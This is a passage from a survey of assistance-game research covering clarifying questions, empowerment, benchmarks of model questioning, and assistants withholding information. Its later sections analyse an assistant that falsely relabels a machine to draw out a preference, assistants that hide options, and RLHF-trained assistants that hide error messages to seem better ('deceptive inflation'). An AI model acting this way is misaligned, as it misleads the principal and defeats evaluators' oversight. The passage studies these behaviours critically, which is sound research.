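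The experiment includes no RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual method, in which people compare single replies, doesn't suit this game because more than half of the assistant's actions are moves, and nobody can say whether moving left was better than moving up. Their results therefore show that assistance beats imitation in this game, but not whether it would beat a well-trained reward learner. The assistant also knows nothing about the building that the principal doesn't, so the game has no equivalent of the diversion notice.

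They suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a task in mind and another judging whether the conversation completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests the program must pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs she would never notice.

### A guarantee for repeated assistance

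AssistanceZero works well in one game but comes with no guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for their repeated game with changing goals. They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between a benchmark and what the two players actually earned:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward actually earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most points over all the rounds, given the goals that came up. Suppose it would have earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds. With α = 0.632, the benchmark is 0.632 × 900, or about 569 points, so players who earned 540 have a regret of about 29.

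With ten goals and ten actions on each side, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, so the best pair is hard to find. But the problem has a helpful structure. The assistant's policy is like a menu that fixes one response to each action the principal can take, and she picks whichever item suits her goal that day. A new item adds less to a long menu than to a short one, a kind of diminishing return called submodularity.

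The factor 1 − 1/e, about 63%, is typical of such problems. In the simplest one, someone builds a menu of k items by repeatedly adding whichever item helps most. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible menu, so after k additions at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left. That is about 30% for three items and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, for longer menus. The same 1 − 1/e factor applies to the assistance game, although that game is more complicated.

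Their first pair of algorithms has regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. A second pair has regret that grows roughly as √T, if the principal and assistant agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of the principal's actions stand for policies the assistant should adopt. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round drops to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds with the first pair and after 100 with the second. The actual numbers of rounds are larger and grow with the number of actions, so an agreed code could save the principal a lot of time.

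The guarantee has two demanding conditions. The assistant must see the reward after every round, although it never sees the goal. The sequence of goals must also be independent of what the players do, which rules out a principal whose tastes change in response to her assistant.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

The 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses still form a fixed list, because every plan fills the same grid with the same ten types of block. But a designer can't list beforehand everything that someone shopping for a cake may care about, such as allergies, local produce or what is already in the cupboard. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set of goals grow and shrink during the conversation. A principal might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to a vanilla cake for 12, and add that she wants no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals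 the assistant has satisfied.

The GOOD system has a language model propose sets of goals that fit the conversation. In one version, the model then compares pairs of these sets and picks the more likely one. A clear win adds 2 to a set's wins, and a clear loss adds 2 to its losses. The system estimates how likely a set is as (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2), and acts on sets that score at least 85% with little uncertainty. Two clear wins and no losses give 5/6, or 83%, which isn't enough. A third clear win raises the score to 7/8, or 87.5%, and the assistant can act on that set.

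Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that used the same language model but simply read the whole conversation before each action. Human judges scored the grocery results at 75% with GOOD and 65% without it. For a simulated household robot, the scores were 63% and 44%, partly because the plain assistant often lost track of long conversations and repeated useless actions. GOOD took about 14 minutes per household task, compared with 4 for the plain assistant.

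Language models played all the principals, working from 14 written profiles. The assistants ran on small models from 2025, so a current model might gain less from an explicit list of goals. GOOD also meets only part of the definition of an assistance game. It maintains a belief about the goals, but it prompts a language model for a suitable next action instead of calculating which plan would be best under that belief.

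### A principal who is still learning what she likes

So far, the principal has known θ from the start. But people often have to try something before they know whether they like it, as with durian or coriander. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a principal in this position who faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round, she requests an option, the assistant chooses that option or another, and only she sees the reward. Neither knows the goal at the start, and the assistant can learn about it only from how her requests change.

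Suppose the assistant orders the principal's lunch. She knows the curry, which is worth 0.5 to her. A new dish is worth 1 on four days out of five and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. She tries it once, on a bad day, and asks for curry from then on. An assistant that assumes she knows her own tastes treats each request as more evidence that she prefers curry. If it always orders whatever she has requested most, they can settle on curry permanently, and she gets 0.3 less per lunch on average than she would from the new dish.

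This mistake reinforces itself, unlike the random slips of a Boltzmann-rational principal. Chan and colleagues prove that a different assistant can prevent it by making her try every dish again from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise ordering the dish she requests most. Her average loss then shrinks to zero, as long as she most often requests whichever dish has been best so far.

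They also trained assistants for five simulated learners, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no assistant.

| How the principal learns | Assistant models her learning correctly | Assistant thinks she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
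| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Explores almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with an assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked than with no assistant. The near-perfect explorer did slightly worse even when the assistant had the right model, because the assistant's training was only approximate. But the assistant didn't always need exactly the right model to help. One trained for the learner in the first row helped all the others except the near-perfect explorer.

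The learner who gained most from help does poorly alone, because she abandons a good dish after a single bad day. But her next request always reveals whether the last dish pleased her, so the assistant can reconstruct every reward and plan the exploration itself. Across 12 learning rules, those whose early choices revealed more about the best option did better with help. All the learners were simulated, and real people may not follow any of these rules.

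### Enlarging what the principal can do

Another approach has the assistant increase the principal's influence over what happens, called empowerment, without inferring a goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate it with a person facing four doors. Door A is too small for her, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal concludes, wrongly, that she wants door B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens B and C, because also opening A or D would not give her any more influence.

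Their method, *AvE* (2020), adds empowerment to whatever else the robot should care about, such as avoiding collisions:

reward = original reward + c × the principal's empowerment

The weight c sets how much her empowerment counts. The NeurIPS reviewers praised the results, which included a study with real users, but noted that the test settings were simplistic.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues extended the idea to longer and more complex tasks, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They measure empowerment by mutual information, meaning how much her present action reveals about the future state. If she uses doors B and C equally often and they lead to different rooms, her action carries 1 bit of information about her destination. If she can reach only one room, it carries none.

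They prove that more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for her average reward, but only if she plans far ahead, can reach every state, and is equally likely to have any of a uniformly spread set of goals. The last condition is the least realistic. It fails, for example, if her calendar makes it 80% likely that her goal is to attend a noon meeting. We can also infer little about her reward for the goal she actually has from a guarantee about the average over goals.

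Their measure also depends on how she actually behaves. If she uses door C nine times out of ten, her action carries only 0.47 bits. If she always uses it, her action carries none, although she may be getting exactly what she wants. An assistant that maximised this number would have no reason to keep door C open for her.

The measure also doesn't reflect whether she understands what her actions will do. Suppose the assistant holds seats on both the diverted 9:00 and the coach. Her choice determines when she arrives, so she has influence over the outcome even if she still believes the train will get her there by noon. Telling her about the diversion opens no new route, so an assistant that only counted her possible outcomes would have no reason to mention it. It might also take a stranger's seat on a full coach to give her another option.

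Keeping both seats still makes sense while her goal is unclear, for the same reason as making the dough before choosing the filling. But if the assistant has to release one of the seats before the train leaves at 9:00, it needs to know why she is travelling.

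## Asking before acting

If the principal is awake, the assistant can ask why she is travelling. But every question takes some of her time, and some answers wouldn't change what the assistant does. Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model assistants. Let b be the assistant's belief about the principal's goal, and V(b) the expected reward of the best action under that belief. If she gives answer y to a question, the belief becomes b_y, and the question is worth:

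value of information = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should ask if this is more than the question costs. If no question is worth its cost, it should act.

In the first train calculation, after hearing the order, the assistant gave a 75% probability that she was travelling for the meeting. On a diverted day, its best booking without asking is the coach, worth 2.25 on average. If it first asks why she is travelling, it will book either the coach for the meeting (worth 3) or the 9:00 for the colleague (worth 4), for an average of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25. Asking is worth the difference, which is 1. On a normal day, asking is worth nothing because the 9:00 is the best booking for either goal.

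The wording of the question also matters. If she hasn't seen the diversion notice, the assistant learns nothing about her goal by asking "Do you still want the 9:00?", even on a diverted day, because she would say yes whichever goal she had.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The right action is worth 1, the wrong action is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

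Act at once: 0.7

Ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Now suppose the principal can correct a wrong action at a cost of 0.2.

Act, and let her correct mistakes: 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94

The question is no longer worth asking, because asking always loses 0.1, while a correction loses 0.2 but is needed in only three cases out of ten, for an average loss of 0.06. Asking becomes the better choice again if a correction loses more than 1/3. This might be true of a non-refundable ticket or a deleted file, which is harder to correct than a draft email.

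This calculation assumes that she notices the mistake and that her correction settles what she meant. "Not that one" is enough when there are only two readings, but it may not be when there are more, and people often say little else. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people answer a planning assistant's questions and judge its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact the assistant needed to fix the plan. The figure was 7% when a language model played the same part without being tuned to behave like these people. Tests with simulated users may therefore make corrections look more useful than they are.

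Many assistants follow a simpler rule and ask until they are, say, 90% confident, whatever the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in a guessing game where the assistant identified either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease, for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question in both versions, the value-of-information assistant kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the confidence-rule assistant had stopped. Across all their tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

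The model did badly when the penalty for asking was high. With 0.20 points deducted per question, it ended one version of the game with −0.96 points, while an assistant that never asked got 0. An assistant that correctly calculated the value of asking shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that also takes corrections into account. REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the hidden goal is a sentence describing what the principal means.

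In the question-answering version, a language model first proposes five guesses about what she means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts an answer and scores it against every guess. To estimate the value of a question, REVOIR simulates the reply she would give if each guess were true, updates the weights, and scores the answer it would then write. It averages these scores and subtracts a penalty for long messages. If she can correct mistakes, it simulates her corrections in the same way and adds their benefit to the value of acting. It asks only if asking has a higher total than acting.

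The first test, CondAmbigQA, asks ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The figures below are for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is an ordinary agent that reasons in words before each step, and REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values questions only for reducing its uncertainty. The figures for REVOIR and REIGN use their largest allowance for message length.

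| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions, if the user can correct it | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| REIGN | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when the user could correct an answer as when the user could not, consistent with the worked example. ReAct asked slightly more. The scores are too close to show that REVOIR's answers were better with this model. With two stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than the ReAct agents, which asked very few questions.

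Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions. Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently with more effort. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, however, direct answers beat every method that could ask, as long as the model did more than minimal reasoning. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions, and the grader did not penalize the extra names. Covering every reading is a sensible alternative to asking when the extra answers do little harm.

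In the second test, ADAPT, an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with published results for other methods using the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the simulated people were familiar, meaning that the fine-tuned policy had trained on them or that REVOIR's prompt included their preferences among its examples.

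| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

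With examples, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions, and it needed no training. But much of this advantage came from how it stored its beliefs. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule for asking but weighed whole lists of preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, so a good rule for asking helps little when the guesses behind it are poor.

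### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

REIGN chooses questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the goal. In the train example, learning why the principal is travelling removes 0.81 bits of uncertainty whether or not the railway has diverted the 9:00. The question therefore scores the same on both days, although the answer changes the booking on only one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their method would maximise information gain if its only reward were being sure of the goal. In the question-answering test, when the first answer was final, REIGN continued to about nine questions but never reached REVOIR's best score.

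A fact can greatly affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In one of the planning tasks from Tang and colleagues, the assistant chooses a blend of ingredients for candy, and its price records are out of date. Today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the company loses that money whether or not the assistant asks. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it is useful.

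Some facts also matter only in combination with others. In a task about planning shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but it does once the assistant knows the day's other changes. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the value of asking about a fact like this.

### What current models ask about

Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks to test whether models ask about the facts that matter. In these tasks, the person giving the instructions knows things about the situation that aren't in the assistant's records. Many of the facts that change the best plan have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't change it. In the ride-planning task, for example, the best plan depends on the fact that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not on the fact that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

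GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the four models tested, yet its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. On a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 an impossible one, its first plans averaged 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it was told every fact at the start. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. In the main group of large tasks, they showed no real preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered in those tasks, despite asking about 11 questions per task.

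The test is stricter than many real conversations because the person answers only questions about specific objects. An assistant that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no information, though a helpful colleague would probably answer that question.

Other tests also find models asking the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a user, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of information tasks. Across all models, 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries tend to stop asking too soon. Instructing them to ask ten questions was a wasteful remedy. On average, 4.8 questions addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were about unimportant details,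 and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies goals that a person doesn't state because she is wrong about the assistant's situation. For example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to use her credit card at the end of the month. It pays at once from her current account, and she incurs overdraft fees.

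The test used 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks. Each of four models was told some of a person's goals, the plan she expected, and how her understanding of the starting position differed from the real one. It then had to name all her goals. None of the models asked her anything, but the instruction to name the goals did little to invite questions.

Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions first, with another language model answering for the person. On the block problems, Gemma 4 26B rose from 13% to 42% completely correct with one wording of the final instruction, and from 11% to 47% with another. But on problems about planetary rovers, Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 52% to 37% and from 43% to 32%. Both models also became more likely to add goals the person didn't have.

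The simulated person's answers explain some of this. They often listed every goal, so part of Gemma's improvement may show only that it could copy them. Other answers were wrong, such as those implying that the model already had the full list of goals. Because a question's usefulness depends on the answer, any estimate of its value should account for the chance that the answer is mistaken.

### When the principal has no preference to report

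A principal may also be unable to answer. Suppose that in the example with two readings, there is a probability k that she knows which one she means. The value of the question then falls from 0.3 to 0.3k. If asking itself lowers the payoff by 0.1, it is worth asking only if k is above 1/3.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking which depth she prefers won't help her. They borrow three categories from economics to describe what she needs instead:

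| Kind of feature | Example | What lets her form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question is enough |
| Experience | A style she has to see | Examples to react to |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

One study asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation.

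The CoShop benchmark simulates shoppers who start with only a few preferences and form more during the conversation. After up to five turns, the assistant recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed. The pair succeeds if she picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

None of the five models scored above 56% for clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences at the start, but for only 27.6% of shoppers when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or an explanation.

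Saracay and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The assistants' final reports left out or misdescribed features, so shoppers couldn't always recognise the right item when it was there. Shoppers also came out of the conversations with too few preferences, on average at most 54% of the full set. Models typically gave no explanations, even though their instructions described the three categories. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%, so part of the problem is easy to fix.

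Newer models may do better. The simulated shoppers are also easier to help than real ones, because they need to hear about a feature only once and never change their minds.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in writing and drawing. Someone who wants an essay with "a unique tone" may not know which tone until she has read one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The researchers trained small models to help users discover such preferences, and 75 people who wrote with the models were more satisfied and finished sooner than with the alternatives. Just instructing a model to do this was less reliable. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked simulated users questions they couldn't answer and did worse than without it, while Qwen3 8B offered concrete options and improved. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), people said that 63%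 of the 169 preferences they rated had come from seeing something on the screen they could react to, rather than already being on their minds.

Showing options gives the assistant more influence than asking does. Kim and colleagues assume that the user already leans towards some preferences and only has to discover them. They acknowledge that the assistant would have more influence over what a user comes to want if she had no initial leaning. *Constructive Alignment* argues that even asking about a preference helps to form it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

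The formula for the value of information assumes that an answer reveals the principal's goal without changing it. But if she has no settled view on trains and coaches, her answer may depend on whether the assistant first shows her the arrival times or a photograph of the cramped seats.

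## Telling the principal what the assistant knows

The assistant can tell the principal about the diversion and let her choose again, instead of asking why she is travelling. On a diverted day, this is worth 3.25 on average, the same as asking, because either way she gets the right booking for her goal. But telling her doesn't require the assistant to have a list of her possible goals, and she may think of an option it hadn't considered, such as joining by phone.

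Emmons and colleagues found three reasons an assistant might withhold information from the principal even when it shares her goal, and worked out when each reason no longer applies.

### A game in which each side sees only part

Their partially observable assistance game takes the elements of CIRL and adds what each player sees. After every step, a rule gives the probability that the principal observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴿ:

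O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ)

Here s′ is the new state, and aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions the two players have just taken. Because this rule depends on their actions, the assistant can change what the principal sees without changing anything else, for example by leaving a train off a list.

One signal is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state, but not the reverse. A full timetable is more informative than the same timetable with some lines blacked out. The assistant's action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same reward but give the principal a more informative signal whatever she does. So an assistant that skips a report to save time for something useful is not interfering.

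Sometimes the best assistant reveals its own failures. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The principal then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5.

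The assistant in this example has no private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that in all such cases, at least one of the best pairs of policies involves no interfering actions.

### Passing on knowledge by leaving things out

Suppose the principal asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant can see which are compatible. It can't write to her, but it can remove versions from the list. Her reward is 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

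Suppose versions 3 and 7 are available and only version 7 is compatible. The principal picks the right one half the time if she sees the full list. If the assistant removes version 3, she always picks version 7. In every best pair of policies for this game, the assistant removes entries. The principal doesn't need to know that entries are missing, because she can treat the list as complete and still do as well as possible.

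There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to edit the list, and all except leaving it unchanged count as interfering actions. But Emmons and colleagues reach a different conclusion when they judge the assistant's whole policy and assume that the principal knows it. If she knows that the assistant removes whatever is incompatible, she can learn from the short list that version 7 will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list, but she can't learn that version 3 is available, as she could from the full list. Neither list is more informative than the other, so the policy doesn't interfere, although nearly all its actions do.

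Judging whole policies can also reveal when the assistant interferes by doing nothing. If the assistant knows a door is locked and so doesn't try the handle, the principal can't learn that the door is locked by watching the assistant try it.

They prove that every game has a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. If a policy withholds something, the assistant can switch to a more informative one, and the principal can act as if she hadn't seen the extra information. The result extends to two players the familiar fact that free information never hurts a single rational decision-maker.

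If the assistant can communicate openly with the principal, it doesn't need to take even a single interfering action. It can leave the list alone and write to her that version 7 works with her software. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one best pair of policies then has no interfering actions, and the principal can take everything she sees at face value. Their theorem assumes that messaging carries no penalty and that she understands the messages. They expect interference to matter in practice because messages take time to read and the two sides may misunderstand each other.

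### Drawing out a preference

The second reason concerns what the assistant wants to find out. The principal is choosing between two computers in a shared cluster, where some machines are built around graphics chips (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) from Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. Her favourite machine on offer is worth 1 to her. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice will be worth 10.

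Today, both machines have CPUs. If the principal sees this, she takes the make she prefers, worth 1, and the assistant learns nothing about her preference on GPUs. If it considers both preferences equally likely, it averages 5 on the later choice, for a total of 6. If it instead relabels one of today's machines as a GPU machine, her choice reveals whether she prefers GPUs. She then gets the make she prefers only half the time, worth 0.5 on average, but the later choice is worth 10, for a total of 10.5.

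This policy interferes however one judges it. The principal could make it unnecessary by using a code, such as picking the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs", but few people would pick a machine they don't want just to send a message. Messages from the assistant alone wouldn't help, because the assistant lacks information that only the principal has. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both can send messages, the assistant never needs to interfere and the principal never needs a code.

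They defend the example by pointing out that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one. This is not very convincing, because one answer about GPUs would cover many later decisions, just as the trick does. Asking would also let her have the make she prefers today.

### Sparing her a choice she may get wrong

The third reason can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose the principal has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. After reading the summary, she values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

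If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, her results are:

| What she reads | Values she compares | Chance she picks the better setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The manual averages (6.99 + 0.73) / 2 = 3.86, slightly less than the summary. When the manual shows that little is at stake, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. The summary doesn't show her when the choice hardly matters, so she stays careful.

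The advantage depends on β. The manual does better when β is below about 0.77, and both averages approach 4 as β grows well beyond 1. But for any β above zero, Emmons and colleagues can choose rewards that make the summary better.

This reason remains even if the assistant can freely tell the principal what it knows, because her problem isn't a lack of information. The reason disappears if she always picks the option she believes is best.

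The example is less persuasive than the arithmetic suggests. Emmons and colleagues explain that a long manual is easy to misread, but their calculation does not include its length. The result comes from the Boltzmann model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. But someone who reads that the second setting is slightly better may well choose it every time. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives other theoretical support for the general idea that help can harm. It shows that when finding things out takes effort, advice from an AI system can lead to worse decisions, because it also affects how much a person learns for herself.

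### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding things has both a benefit and a cost. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The principal sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products, but it can communicate what it sees only by hiding products from her. She then chooses among the rest by their first quality, with Boltzmann noise. However many products the assistant hides, it should hide those with the lowest second quality, treating any second quality it can't see as average.

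In 30,000 simulated games for each setting, an assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing. An assistant that saw the second quality of more products had reason to hide more. When it saw the second quality of two products and the principal chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted what she knew.

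We can work out the extreme cases exactly. The table gives the average value of the product she ends up with.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second qualities, principal chooses perfectly | Assistant sees all five, principal chooses perfectly | Assistant sees all five, principal chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
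| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

"Perfectly" means she always takes the visible product with the highest first quality. If the assistant could instead tell such a principal all five second qualities, she would average 1.48. Hiding the right two or three products therefore gives her a little under 60% of the benefit of being told.

### When she doesn't know the assistant's policy

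Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a principal who knows the assistant's policy may be less certain about the world, but her probabilities will still be right on average. This also holds if she doesn't know the policy but has accurate probabilities for the policies the assistant might be following. Most people who use an assistant know much less than this about how it decides what to show them.

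An assistant still has good reason to filter. When it searches the web, it has to leave out nearly everything it finds, and a principal who had to read it all would get little help from the assistant. In the version example, she gets a working installation without knowing about the filter. Explaining every omission would take up the time that filtering is meant to save.

But if she believes the list is complete, she will believe that version 3 is unavailable. This does no harm in the game, which ends once she has installed something. In real life, she might tell a colleague that version 3 no longer exists, or want it for another machine. She also can't correct the assistant if it wrongly hides an option she wants, because she has no way of noticing. The version example avoids this problem by assuming that every principal wants the same thing. In the train example, if the assistant hid the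 diverted 9:00 from the booking page, she would take the coach even if she was travelling to be with her colleague. With a 75% chance that she is going for the meeting, hiding the train is worth 2.25 on average and telling her about the diversion is worth 3.25.

Developers' published rules can give her some idea of the policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, promises further transparency when OpenAI adapts that behaviour in significant ways. But she can't learn from a general document which lines are missing from today's list. Anthropic gives its Claude models a test they can apply case by case. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation.

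Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could show when they are interfering and let people override it. The assistant could end the version list with a note that it has hidden one incompatible version, and a button to show it. It could also link the summary to the manual. Both changes would keep most of the benefit of interfering, and the principal would no longer have to know the assistant's policy in advance. The false GPU label would stop working if the assistant disclosed it, because it works only if she believes it. It seems sensible to allow only interference that still works when disclosed, at least for an assistant that really does share her goal.

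### When training rewards a good impression

An example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) shows how much that condition matters. A shopper can buy product A, which is worth 0, or product B, which is worth 2 if it has both of two features and −1 otherwise. All four combinations of features are equally likely, and the assistant can tell her about only one feature. A loyal assistant would mention a missing feature if there was one. If it instead mentioned a feature that B has, she would know that B has both and buy it. This would happen in one case out of four, so she would average 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

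An assistant rewarded for seeming helpful will instead mention a feature that B has whenever it can. The shopper then knows only that B has at least one of the features, so the expected value of buying it is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but its advice is worth nothing to her, even if she understands how it behaves.

Training on human feedback, as in RLHF, can produce assistants like this, because people reward what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The person giving feedback sees only the log, so if it doesn't mention an installation, they can't tell whether the assistant never tried or hid a failure.

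Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0, and attempts succeed half the time. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, so she scores an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the assistant does | True average | Average as it looks to her |
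|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on the principal's feedback favours hiding errors, although she is better off when they are visible. Training would stop favouring this only if she thought an empty log was at least 80% likely to conceal a failure. In the CUDA example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant turned logging on because its reward depended on what happened rather than on how things looked.

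Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant looks better than the best policy because people overestimate the assistant more. Suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to keep people from underestimating it. For example, if the log normally shows nothing after a success and the evaluator takes this to mean the assistant did nothing, training may favour long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser proving how much work she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

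They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The problem would vanish if evaluators knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly from it, but nobody expects that.

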